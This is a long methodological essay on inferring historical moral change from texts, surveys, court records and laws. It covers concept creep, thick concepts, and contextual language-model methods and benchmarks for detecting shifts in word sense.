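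A change in who was writing could also have affected the later rise. The researchers estimate that men made up 92 per cent of book authors in 1944 and 66 per cent in 1998. The study found that the ranking of book genres hardly changed from one year to the next (the average correlation was 0.966), but a genre can grow a great deal over fifty years without changing the ranking much in any single year. The figures also leave out magazines.

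The study's comparison with the Japanese census mixes differences between occupations with changes over time. Across 18 occupations and several census years, women's share of an occupation correlated with its text score at 0.364 (p = 0.001). Much of this correlation could come from lasting differences, such as geisha being women and lawyers mostly men. Repeated figures for the same occupation also aren't independent, and with only 18 independent observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant. No single occupation showed a significant correlation over time, since each had at most nine census figures.

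### When the average doesn't move

Not every text measure shows progress. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, studied 58 stigmatised groups in Google Books from 1900 to 2000. For each group in each decade, they selected the ten traits out of 414 whose vectors were closest to the group's labels, and averaged how positive or negative those traits were. The average over all groups hardly changed. According to the Japanese study, earlier work by Charlesworth and others on books from 1800 to 1999 found a similar pattern, in which the traits associated with a group changed a lot but their average pleasantness often stayed much the same.

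If this is right, the disappearance of insulting words for a group doesn't show that writers came to respect it, because other insults may have replaced them. To test competing explanations, Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler repeated the analysis with the genre-balanced COHA and with fewer labels. For some of the groups, they also controlled for changes in the labels' meanings, the number of meanings each label had, and its frequency. The average stayed flat each time.

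The lists of traits raise doubts that these controls don't settle. "Patient" is among the top traits for people with heart attacks in both 1900 and 2000, probably because doctors refer to them as patients rather than because writers thought they were patient. In 2000, "spiteful", "sloppy" and "suave" all appear in the lists for blind people, homeless people and gangs. This is more likely to be because rare words tend to have similar vectors than because writers saw the three groups as so alike. The control for frequency covered the labels but not the traits.

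The average could also hide changes in opposite directions, since 25 of the 58 groups had their own trends. The researchers suggest that negativity moves to another group as attacking the first becomes less acceptable. That may happen, but rising and falling curves would also appear if each group's reputation changed for separate reasons.

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler cite repeated surveys in which negative attitudes to some groups slowly declined between the early 2000s and 2020. This decline doesn't contradict the flat average in the text series, which ends in 2000 and covers many groups that the surveys left out. A fair comparison would use the same groups in the same years.

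### Questions and memories that drift

A survey that covers the same subject for decades may change the wording of its questions. Gallup's polls on interracial marriage are among the longest series on a moral issue in America. In 1958, interviewers asked about marriages between "white and colored people", and 4 per cent approved. They later asked about "whites and nonwhites", and then about black and white people. By 2021, approval had reached 94 per cent. Changes in wording could not explain a rise that large, but they could easily explain a difference of a few points between one poll and the next.

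A survey question can change meaning even when its wording stays the same. If a pollster had asked in every decade whether "discrimination" was wrong, people would have answered about different things as the word changed. Questions that describe an act, such as refusing to rent a flat to someone because of their religion, are safer than questions that name a category. Census terms can also change meaning. A "secretary" in the nineteenth century was usually a man with confidential duties. Other terms are ambiguous, and Garg and colleagues left out "conductor" because it can mean a musician or a railway worker.

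*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) gives good reason not to rely on older people's memories where no survey exists. People in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and people have said so for at least 70 years. Yet people surveyed in later years rated the morality of their contemporaries no worse than people surveyed earlier had. Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion to two known biases: people notice bad news more than good, and bad memories fade faster than good ones or lose more of their emotional force.

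People's memories of moral decline therefore don't support a text score that shows the same decline. The score may even reflect the same complaint, because authors of every period write that manners are getting worse. People's reports about their contemporaries, which stayed steady over time, are better evidence than memories, but they don't prove that behaviour stayed the same, because people may have behaved better while expecting more of one another.

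### Evidence from before polling

For earlier periods, historians have to infer moral judgments from what people did. Laws have exact dates, and their effects don't depend on later changes in vocabulary. But a law shows what those in power agreed to, and in Britain before 1832 few people could vote. A law may also come long after opinion has changed, or a government may impose it on people who disagree, as the Allied occupation did in Japan.

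Petitions record the views of people who couldn't vote, including many women. But the number of signatures depends on how well the campaign was organised. A campaign with paid agents and printed forms can collect more signatures than it did the year before, even if nobody has changed their mind. Petitions from the opposing side help correct for this, as does checking whether the signatures came from many towns or a few.

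Court records can reveal a moral judgment that contradicts the law. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, even when they were plainly worth more, so that the thief would live. The legal writer William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". These verdicts show reluctance to hang thieves decades before Parliament changed the law, and the evidence is a number, which can't drift in meaning. A historian could count such verdicts at the Old Bailey and test whether they became more common when the court's language moved towards mercy, since the verdicts don't depend on word vectors even though they come from the same trials as the speeches.

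Sermons state moral judgments more openly than any of these other sources, and often give reasons. But the judgments are those of preachers, mostly ones whose sermons someone chose to print. Sermons are most useful for comparing churches in the same years, or the same church before and after a dispute.

A dated dictionary entry can show that a word had a certain sense by a certain year, which helps to rule out semantic drift, but it can't show how many people approved of the thing the word named. The first citation may also come long before the sense is common, as with "gay". Dictionaries are therefore most useful alongside the other records. Researchers can use a dictionary to check that the word still named the same practice, then use laws, petitions and verdicts to check how people judged it.

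### Slavery as a test case

Slavery suits this kind of test because Britain and the United States argued about it in the same language but at different times. In 1792, the House of Commons received 519 petitions against the slave trade. Parliament ended the British trade in 1807. In 1833, more than a million people signed petitions, and Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the empire. Most of the change in British books should therefore come before 1840, and some before 1800, the starting point of many text studies.

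American opinion on slavery was divided. Northern states abolished it between the 1770s and the early nineteenth century, some gradually. Organised campaigning against slavery grew in the 1830s, and the House of Representatives refused to consider antislavery petitions from 1836 to 1844. Southern politicians defended slavery more boldly in this period, and Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good" in 1837. The country abolished slavery in 1865, after the Civil War. In the early twentieth century, many American historians described slavery as fairly benign, a view that other historians attacked in the 1950s.

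These events lead to predictions for the moral score of "slavery" that a text measure could fail.

| Period | British books | Northern American books | Southern American books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1840 | falls, from an already low level | falls, mainly after 1830 | begins to rise in the 1830s |
| 1840–1860 | stays low | keeps falling | rises or stays high |
| 1865–1900 | stays low | stays low | falls, though some writers still defend it |
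| 1900–1930 | little change | may rise somewhat | may rise somewhat |
| After 1950 | little change | falls | falls |

Northern and Southern books need separate scores because an average can hide the dispute between the regions. If the score in Northern books falls from −0.20 to −0.40 while the score in Southern books rises from 0.00 to +0.20, and both regions publish equally many words, the American average stays at −0.10. The curve by Xie and colleagues, which drops around the 1860s, combines books from all English-speaking countries, so it can't be used to test these predictions. Google separates American from British books by place of publication, but American publishers reprinted many British works.

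The war itself has to be taken out of the score. "Slavery" appeared near words for battle and death in the 1860s, but so did words such as "Virginia" and "cotton", which the moral argument affected less. A researcher can subtract their change from that of "slavery":

effect = (S_after − S_before) − (C_after − C_before)

S is the score of "slavery" and C is the average score of the comparison words. In a hypothetical case where S falls from −0.10 to −0.30 and C falls from +0.05 to −0.10, S changes by −0.20 and C changes by −0.15. The effect is the difference between these changes, −0.05. The other three quarters of the fall in S would have come from the war and other influences that the words shared.

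It would count against the measure if the British curve stayed level until the 1860s and then dropped along with the American one, or if the score recovered as soon as writers stopped discussing the war. The hardest test compares two publications from the 1850s. William Lloyd Garrison's newspaper *The Liberator* attacked slavery, and the Southern magazine *De Bow's Review* defended it. If "slavery" gets about the same score in both, the measure can't detect the disagreement that its curve is meant to trace over time.

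A measure based on word vectors might well fail such a check, because word vectors capture which words occur together rather than what a writer asserts about them. Southern authors who denied that slavery was cruel also put "slavery" near "cruel", so a heated defence of slavery can look like an attack on it.

Researchers also need to check the meaning of "slavery", even though its main sense has been stable. American colonists in the 1770s called British taxes slavery, and around 1910 campaigners against forced prostitution called it "white slavery". A rise in such uses would change the word's score even if people's judgment of the institution stayed the same. Researchers could remove these uses, or check whether the score for "slaveholder", which has fewer other senses, changes at the same time.

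## Concept creep, where the change of meaning is itself moral

A researcher who follows the word "slavery" wants to remove changes in its meaning before measuring attitudes. With a word like "bullying", this can also remove the moral change the researcher wants to measure. The word's meaning widened when people began to use it for office workers shutting out a colleague, but they may have done so because they had come to see this behaviour as a serious wrong.

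In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named this kind of widening "concept creep" and described it in six concepts: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) explains that such concepts spread horizontally, to new kinds of case, and vertically, to milder ones. Psychologists in the 1970s used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The concept then spread horizontally to shunning and to behavior in offices and online, and vertically to acts that are unintentional, happen only once or target an equal.

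Vylomova and Haslam (2021), in *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, describe similar changes in four other concepts.

| Concept | Earlier use in psychology | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | physical dependence on a substance | compulsive gambling or shopping |
| Harassment | unwelcome sexual approaches | other kinds of unwanted attention |
| Prejudice | open hostility to ethnic or racial groups | unconscious bias, condescension, bias against other groups |
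| Trauma | living through a life-threatening event outside normal experience | indirect experience, fairly common events |

Haslam suggested that Western societies had become more sensitive to harm, and that a real decline in violence may have contributed. As violent bigotry became rarer, for example, people began to apply "racism" to subtler kinds of prejudice. He thought a wider concept could bring help to people whose suffering nobody had recognised, but could also make severe harms seem trivial.

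### Measuring breadth and severity

Text studies look for horizontal creep in a word's breadth, meaning how varied its contexts are. A program turns each sentence containing the word into a vector, so that sentences with similar content have similar vectors. The breadth of N sentences from one period is the average distance between them:

B = Σ [1 − cos(s_i, s_k)] / [N(N − 1)/2]

Here s_i and s_k are the vectors of two sentences, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose three sentences about school bullies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a breadth of 0.2. If a sentence about an office replaces one of them and the similarities become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the breadth rises to 0.5.

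Vertical creep should affect the emotional intensity of the words nearby. If people use "trauma" for milder events, calmer words should occur near it. Researchers use a survey in which people rated how calm or agitated each word made them feel, from 1 to 9, and compute

A = Σ n_j a_j / Σ n_j

where n_j is the number of times word j occurs within five words of the concept, and a_j is its rating. With invented ratings of 7 for "war" and 5 for "divorce", "trauma" scores 6.5 if it occurs three times near "war" and once near "divorce". With the counts reversed, it scores 5.5.

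Vylomova and Haslam studied addiction, bullying, harassment, prejudice and trauma in about 826,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2017, and in general American texts from the same years. They concluded that most of the concepts had become broader and milder. All five also became more frequent in the abstracts, "trauma" most steeply, but "prejudice" became slightly rarer in the general texts. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam's earlier *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (2019) found that in psychology texts "bullying" had spread to new areas such as workplaces and had become more closely associated with victims.

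These results fit Haslam's thesis, but breadth can rise without any change in the concept. Baes and Haslam (2026), in *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, examined 109,940 sentences containing "schizophrenia" in American news from 1985 to 2025. The word's breadth rose significantly, even after they controlled for its frequency. Yet the psychiatric sense made up about 95 per cent of the uses they could classify, and its share stayed stable. The metaphorical sense, meaning a contradiction, made up about 4 per cent, and the mistaken sense, meaning "split personality", about 1 per cent.

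Baes and Haslam left about 16 per cent of the sentences unclassified, so they may have undercounted the minor senses. Still, the simplest explanation is that journalists wrote about the same illness in more settings, such as courts and health policy. The same could be true of "trauma" in psychology. If researchers first studied soldiers and later also studied refugees and nurses, the word's breadth would rise even if their definition of trauma never changed.

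### "Mental health" and "mental illness" in two corpora

Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, argue that researchers should measure sentiment, breadth and intensity separately, because a word can change in one without changing in the others. They compute sentiment with the formula for A, using ratings of how pleasant each word is. They measure intensity with A itself and also count how often one of 11 adjectives, such as "severe" or "serious", comes before the term. For breadth, they draw up to 50 sentences from each five-year period, giving up to 1,225 pairs, and repeat the draw ten times.

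They applied these measures to "mental health" and "mental illness", with "perception" as a neutral control. The psychology abstracts ran from 1970 to 2016, and the scores for general American texts started in 1990. The table gives each score's correlation with the year. Brackets mark correlations whose 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

| Term | Texts | Sentiment | Breadth | Arousal (A) |
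|---|---|---|---|---|
| mental health | psychology | −0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| mental health | general | (−0.35) | −0.67 | 0.49 |
| mental illness | psychology | −0.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| mental illness | general | 0.48 | (−0.01) | (0.15) |
| perception | psychology | (−0.01) | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| perception | general | (−0.26) | 0.84 | (0.29) |

The researchers take the rising breadth in psychology as support for concept creep, but the control word, "perception", broadened as steadily as "mental illness". "Mental illness" broadened by about 0.002 a year, and "perception" and "mental health" by about 0.001 each. So "mental illness" may have broadened faster than the control, but "mental health" apparently did not. In general texts, the narrowing of "mental health" is based on five data points and is significant in only one of the study's two sets of regression results.

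The more positive sentiment of "mental illness" in general texts could mean that stigma declined, as the researchers suggest, but it could also come from the name of an organisation. An American advocacy group took the name National Alliance on Mental Illness in 2005. In the researchers' lists of neighbouring words, the most common neighbours in the 2010s included "national", "alliance" and "member", none of which made the list in the 1980s. Each mention of the group places "alliance" near "mental illness", whatever the writer thinks of people who are ill.

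The results for intensity don't fit vertical creep well, because milder uses should lower the arousal score, but in psychology it rose for both terms. The share of uses of "mental illness" with an intensifying adjective also rose in psychology before falling. Baes and colleagues suggest that writers may have added "severe" because the term alone had become weaker. If so, the arousal score could rise even as the term lost force, because "severe" counts as a neighbour. American health agencies have also used "serious mental illness" as an official category since the 1990s, which would add "serious" for administrative reasons.

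Baes, Merx and colleagues (2025), in *LSC-Eval*, tested the measures on changes they had made themselves. They chose six terms, including "abuse" and "trauma", and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite about 76,000 sentences from psychology abstracts, producing more positive and more negative versions of some and more and less intense versions of others. To simulate broadening, they took sentences containing related terms and replaced those terms with the target term. They then mixed the altered sentences into samples of ordinary ones, 20 per cent at a time.

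All three measures moved in the intended direction. Raising the share of altered sentences by one standard deviation moved sentiment by 0.61 standard deviations for positive rewrites and 0.31 for negative ones. Intensity moved by 0.64 in both directions, and breadth rose by 0.43. A leading general score of semantic change largely missed the changes in sentiment and intensity, and detected the broadening of only two of the six terms. A historian who used only that score could therefore fail to notice that a word had become an insult.

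The test shows only that the measures respond to changes in context, not what those changes mean. GPT-4o made sentences more positive by changing the words around the term, which are the same words the sentiment score counts. Borrowing sentences from related terms guarantees more varied contexts, whether or not anyone would say the concept had widened.

### How "discrimination" became a moral word

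Concept creep widens concepts that already carry a moral judgment. In *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024) ran four different tests of their earlier proposal that words acquire such judgments through metaphor.

| Evidence | Finding | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 838 words that gained moral relevance between 1800 and the 1990s | neighbours became less concrete | 0.34 standard deviations |
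| 22 subject areas, from food to law | words moved away from concrete areas and towards abstract ones | correlation of −0.65 |
| 273 metaphors involving morality, recorded by dictionary makers | 242 carried a word into morality and 31 out of it | 89 per cent |
| pairs of moral and non-moral compounds, such as "blackmail" and "armchair" | moral compounds were more abstract relative to their parts | 0.28 to 0.43 standard deviations |

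The figures in standard deviations come from dividing each test statistic by the square root of the number of words or pairs. The drop in concreteness was larger at the words' main turning points than at randomly chosen dates, so it isn't just a steady drift. The recorded metaphors are the best evidence, because experts identified them without using word vectors, but they don't show that morality is special, since people use concrete words for many abstract subjects. The compounds are the weakest evidence, because one of the three comparisons was not statistically significant.

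The researchers' main example is "discrimination", which went from telling objects apart to treating people unjustly. It illustrates the change in moral meaning better than it illustrates the metaphor. The concreteness of its neighbours fell only from 2.14 to 2.12, on a scale from 1 to 5, in the 2022 version of the study by Ramezani and colleagues. Treating groups of people differently is also literally a way of telling them apart, so the word may simply have narrowed to one kind of distinction.

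The meaning of "discrimination" kept changing after the word had become an accusation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a diploma and test scores that were unrelated to the job and excluded Black applicants at a higher rate. The United States Supreme Court ruled that these requirements broke the law against discrimination even if the employer had not intended this effect. The ruling widened the legal concept by forbidding something employers had been doing. Treating this change as mere semantic drift would leave out a moral and legal dispute.

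### Can a judgment be separated from a description?

Whether researchers can measure the moral part of such a change separately depends on how words like "cruel" and "abuse" combine description and judgment. Philosophers call the ideas behind these words thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A speaker who uses a thick concept both describes an act and judges it, while one who uses a thin concept, such as "wrong", judges the act but says little about what happened.

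R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, held that the description in a word like "cruel" can be separated from the judgment. He thought that to call an act cruel is to say that it has certain features, such as causing suffering, and to condemn it. A historian could then list those features in neutral words and ask how strongly writers of each period condemned acts that had them. People can keep the description and drop the judgment, as when a football reporter admires a "ruthless" striker, and this supports Hare's view.

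John McDowell argued in 1981 that someone who doesn't grasp a concept's moral point might be unable to apply it to new cases. A dentist and a torturer both knowingly cause pain, and a list of physical features won't explain why only the torturer is cruel. To explain that, one has to ask whether the pain was justified, which is a moral question. If McDowell is right, people who began to call emotional neglect "abuse" had decided that it belonged with beating, so the wider meaning was itself a change in moral standards.

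Defenders of separation can reply that the description need not be a complete list. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that a thick concept can specify only the general kind of feature that makes an act good or bad. "Cruel" might then mean roughly "wrong because of something about the suffering it causes", with each speaker's moral views determining what that something is. This is a good answer to McDowell, but it helps little in measuring texts. If moral views determine which acts people call cruel, a wider use of "cruel" is still evidence that those views changed.

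The history of concepts gives a better reason for caution. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, pointed out that people can disagree about the criteria for using a word of praise or blame, about whether an act meets them, and about what attitude the word expresses. One of his examples is "religious". In early modern England, people began to describe punctual and conscientious conduct as religious, which helped to give commercial life some of the approval that belonged to piety. This extension began as a moral argument but became an ordinary change of meaning as the word acquired a weaker sense. Someone can now attend meetings "religiously" without anyone thinking it pious.

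Defenders of McDowell can answer that "religiously" in its weaker sense no longer expresses the old approval, whereas people still use "abuse" to condemn the acts it has come to include. Researchers can check this claim about how people respond to those acts without settling what thick concepts are.

### Judging the same act at two dates

The check is to describe an act in plain words, without the disputed term, and ask people at two dates how bad the act is. The researcher should ask only afterwards whether they would call it bullying or abuse. A description might read, "For a month, five workers go to lunch together every day and tell a sixth that there is no room." The answers can come out in four ways.

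| | Judgment of the act stays the same | Judgment becomes harsher |
|---|---|---|
| People don't extend the word to it | no change | moral change that the word's range doesn't show |
| People extend the word to it | wider word, same standard | wider word and stricter standard |

Without such a test, a severity score can suggest the opposite of what happened. In this invented example, people rate how bad two acts are on a scale from 0 to 10.

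| Act | Share of uses of "bullying", early | Share, late | Rating, early | Rating, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beating a classmate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 |
| leaving a classmate out | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The average rating of what people call bullying falls from 8 to 7, which makes the word seem milder, even though people now condemn both acts more harshly. The formula that separates sense shares from judgments also works here, with acts in place of senses. The change in shares contributes −2.5 and the change in judgments +1.5. Vertical creep can therefore make a society that is becoming stricter look more tolerant.

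Researchers have run a similar test on psychiatric diagnoses. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American handbook of mental disorders. Between the editions of 1980 and 2013, it found no general tendency for more people to qualify for a diagnosis, though some diagnoses did widen, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Haslam and colleagues think the addition of new disorders may have mattered more than looser criteria for old ones. Comparing diagnoses of the same patients corrected the common impression that criteria had loosened in general, although a diagnosis is not a moral judgment.

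Haslam and colleagues also cite evidence that people with broader concepts make harsher judgments. People with broader concepts of sexism and sexual harassment were more likely to say that a victim of workplace sexism had been harmed and that the men responsible deserved punishment. This supports McDowell's side, but it compares people living at the same time, so it doesn't show that judgments became harsher as the concepts broadened.

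Researchers cannot survey people from 1870, but some court records describe an act in enough detail to compare rulings. In *Evans v. Evans* (1790), an English church court held that rudeness and bad temper were not legal cruelty unless they threatened bodily harm. Around 1870, in *Kelly v. Kelly*, a court granted a wife a separation because her husband's systematic domination had broken her health. A researcher could collect earlier cases with similar facts and check whether judges refused those wives separations. Precedent limited what judges could decide, so the rulings might lag behind opinion.

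People may judge the same act more harshly without having formed a new moral conviction. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some purple dots blue, even when they had been warned about the effect and paid to resist it. In another experiment, people decided whether to allow proposed scientific studies. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

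Vylomova and Haslam cite this work in connection with the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that people underestimate social progress because their definitions of hardship expand. The experiment with proposals would pass the fixed-act test, since people became stricter about the same kind of proposal. But they did so within a single session, probably without changing their minds about what makes research ethical. If violence against children declines, a slap may likewise seem worse because people see fewer beatings.

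Researchers can partly control for this by presenting the act among the same mix of mild and severe cases at both dates. They should also ask what ought to happen, such as whether a school should expel the pupil, because people may use a 0-to-10 scale differently as the worst acts they know of become milder. Neither precaution removes the influence of what people encounter in daily life. To estimate that influence, a researcher could compare towns where violence fell at different times. If judgments of the same slap became harsher in each town only after violence had fallen there, the rarity of severe cases would be a likely cause. If they became harsher everywhere at once, a change in shared moral ideas would be more plausible.

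## Separating a word's senses with contextual language models

To split a change in a word's moral score into the parts due to shifting senses and shifting judgments, researchers need the frequency and moral score of each sense in each period. Contextual language models can in principle provide both, unlike a single vector per word, because they produce a token vector for every occurrence.

Many of these models learn by predicting words that the training program has hidden. In an example from Tahmasebi and Dubossarsky, the model has to supply what a cat did after someone stepped on its tail. The model stores one starting vector for each word. It passes the sentence through a series of layers, each of which adds a weighted mixture of the sentence's other vectors to each word's vector. In "she judged her neighbours with charity", the layers add some of the vectors for "judged" and "neighbours"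 to the vector for "charity". In "he left his money to a charity", they add some of the vectors for "left" and "money" instead, so the two final vectors for "charity" differ. The same model processes the sentences from every decade, so researchers don't have to rotate one decade's vectors to match another's.

### Comparing uses without sorting them

The quickest way to use token vectors is to ignore senses and measure how far apart the uses from two periods are. Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every early use a with every late use b. The other common measure, PRT, compares the average vectors ā and b̄ of the two periods:

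APD = Σ [1 − cos(a, b)] / (n_a × n_b)

PRT = 1 − cos(ā, b̄)

If all token vectors have length 1, the first formula, APD, simplifies to 1 − ā · b̄. The second formula divides ā · b̄ by the lengths of the two averages, which are shorter when the vectors for a word's uses point in different directions. Because APD doesn't adjust for these lengths, it gives a word with several senses a high score even if nothing about the word has changed.

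*Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) added two measures based on matching. AMD averages the distance between each use and its closest counterpart in the other period. SAMD pairs uses one to one, so no use is matched twice. The table gives all four measures for an invented word with two senses whose vectors are at right angles, assuming that all uses of a sense have the same vector.

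| Shares of the two senses, early and late | APD | PRT | AMD | SAMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50, then 50/50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100/0, then 80/20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 95/5, then 5/95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The new sense in the second row barely affects PRT. AMD is 0 in the last row because every use still has a counterpart in the other period, although one sense has almost displaced the other. No measure of this kind shows which sense grew, or whether writers approved of what it named.

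### Working through "charity"

To find a word's senses, a clustering program groups occurrences that have similar vectors, and the researcher reads sentences from each group to see what they have in common. The program should cluster occurrences from all periods together, so that the groups can be compared across periods. Researchers can also start from definitions. Goworek and Dubossarsky had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write definitions of each word, then described each use by its distance from every definition. Historians could take the definitions from a dictionary of the period, which would include senses that a modern model might leave out.

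In an invented example, a researcher draws 200 sentences containing "charity" from the 1850s and 200 from the 1950s, with the same mix of genres, and sorts them by which of two senses the word has. The researcher projects the vector for each use of the word onto one fixed axis from vice to virtue, then averages the scores for each sense in each decade.

| Sense | Uses, 1850s | Uses, 1950s | Score, 1850s | Score, 1950s |
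|---|---|---|---|---|
| kindness towards others | 120 | 20 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| help for the needy | 80 | 180 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| whole word | 200 | 200 | +0.38 | +0.275 |

The word's score falls by 0.105. To hold the shares fixed, the researcher gives each sense its average share over the two decades, 0.35 for kindness and 0.65 for help, and recalculates both scores:

1850s: 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.305

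1950s: 0.35 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.3375

With fixed shares, the score rises by about 0.03. In this example, writers came to think slightly better of helping the needy, and the apparent decline was due entirely to the loss of the older sense.

This result depends heavily on accurate sorting. If the program puts 10 per cent of each sense's uses into the wrong group, the kindness group for the 1950s contains 18 correct uses and 18 that belong to the other sense. Its average score drops from 0.50 to 0.375, as if people had come to value kindness less. The fixed-share score then falls by 0.03 instead of rising by 0.03, so the program gets the direction of the moral change wrong even though it sorts 90 per cent of uses correctly.

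Researchers can correct for this if they label some sentences from each decade by hand. If the program misplaces the same fraction e of both senses, the true share p follows from the measured share q:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For kindness in the 1950s, q is 36/200 = 0.18, which gives the correct share, (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.10. Each group's average score is then a mixture of the true scores in known proportions, so the researcher can solve for those scores too.

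Sample size is the other difficulty. If the scores of single uses have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the rise in the example is about 0.036, slightly more than the rise. The researcher would need around 1,000 uses from each decade for the rise to reach two standard errors. In an average decade of COHA, a word must occur at least about 50 times per million words to reach that number.

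### The SemEval-2020 benchmark

*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of how well programs detect changes in sense. Annotators rated how closely a word's uses in two sentences were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). They worked with up to 100 uses per word from each of two periods. The organisers then searched for the grouping that best kept related uses together and unrelated uses apart. They treated each group as a sense and counted its uses in each period.

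Latin has no native speakers, so its annotators compared uses with dictionary definitions instead. Each word had one annotator and 30 uses from each period. Annotating all four languages took about 1,000 hours and produced about 100,000 judgments.

In the first subtask, teams decided which words had gained or lost a sense. In the second, they ranked the words by how much the share of uses belonging to each sense had changed, which the organisers measured with the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The two subtasks can give different results for the same word. One of the two main senses of *Eintagsfliege*, the German word for a mayfly or a passing fad, rose from 12 of 58 uses in the first period to 85 of 93 in the second. Both senses existed in both periods, so the word counts as unchanged in the first subtask, but it scores 0.66 out of 1 in the second. A word's moral score could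 change a lot in such a case, so the second subtask matters more for moral history.

Of the 33 teams, the best in the first subtask averaged 69 per cent correct, while answering "no change" every time would have scored 58 per cent. For the second subtask, the table gives the correlations with the human ranking for the team with the best average and for a later model, XL-LEXEME.

| Language | Periods | Words | Best team, 2020 | XL-LEXEME, 2023 |
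|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860, 1960–2010 | 37 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| German | 1800–1899, 1946–1990 | 48 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Latin | before and after the start of the Christian era | 40 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Swedish | 1790–1830, 1895–1903 | 31 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The leading teams in 2020 used one vector per word. The best team using token vectors averaged 0.37 across the four languages, compared with 0.53 for the winner. The organisers had reduced all words to their dictionary forms and shuffled the sentences, which probably hurt contextual models more because they normally work with running text.

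Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023), in *XL-LEXEME*, improved on this by training a model on pairs of sentences labelled by whether a word has the same meaning in both. Training minimises

½ [y d² + (1 − y) max(0, 0.5 − d)²]

where d is the distance between the two vectors, and y is 1 for the same meaning and 0 for different meanings. This pulls uses with the same meaning together and pushes the others at least 0.5 apart. The researchers then computed APD. The method failed for Latin, which was scarce in the text that the underlying model had learned from and absent from the labelled pairs.

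This training has a drawback for studying moral change. If one writer defends slavery and another attacks it, "slavery" has the same meaning in both sentences, so training on such a pair would teach the model to ignore the difference in attitude. XL-LEXEME may therefore sort uses into senses well but score the moral judgments expressed within a sense poorly, and it would be safer to score the sorted sentences with another model.

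Multilinguality is not essential to such results, though researchers often credit it for them. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), a model trained only on English pairs scored 0.77 for English and 0.84 for German. The choice of measure also matters. Over seven languages, Goworek and Dubossarsky averaged 0.69 using XL-LEXEME with one-to-one matching on compressed vectors, compared with 0.64 for both APD and PRT on the full vectors.

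*A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) found that comparing a word's uses directly worked significantly better than grouping them into senses, with average pairwise distance (APD) in first place. This is discouraging for the decomposition, which needs senses. But APD may have had an advantage on this benchmark, because it is higher for words with more senses even when their meanings haven't changed, and words with more senses also changed more (the correlation was above 0.7 in English, German and Swedish).

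The same comparison found GPT-4 and XL-LEXEME close to human level in tests that included judging whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. There is less evidence on newer generative models. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* left them out of its test of change detection because giving a model hundreds of uses and asking for one score isn't practical. The decomposition avoids this problem because it needs only one sense label per sentence. *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026) mentions that models such as GPT-3.5 still perform poorly at change detection, especially over short periods, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

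### How much 37 words can show

Phan-Tat and colleagues criticise the benchmark on several grounds, the simplest of which is its size. One English word is worth 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 16 points either way. For correlations, they use Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln [(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

By this formula, the true value for XL-LEXEME's English score of 0.76 could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.87, and the true value for the winning team's 0.42 could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.66. The improvement is probably real, since Cassotti and colleagues found XL-LEXEME significantly better than every 2020 team in both English and German. The difference between 0.76 for training on many languages and 0.77 for training on English alone is not evidence that either method is better.

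Some of the answers may also be wrong. The organisers labelled the German noun *Seminar* as unchanged and ranked it 39th of 48, but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had moved from a university department to a course. In the English texts, the program that marked parts of speech often tagged verbs as nouns, so "without landing" was counted as an occurrence of the noun "land". These mistakes may be one reason "land" was the hardest English word for the teams in the first subtask. In samples of 100 lines from the Swedish texts, Phan-Tat and colleagues counted 212 garbled words in the earlier period and 90 in the later one, so better scanning could account for part of any measured change.

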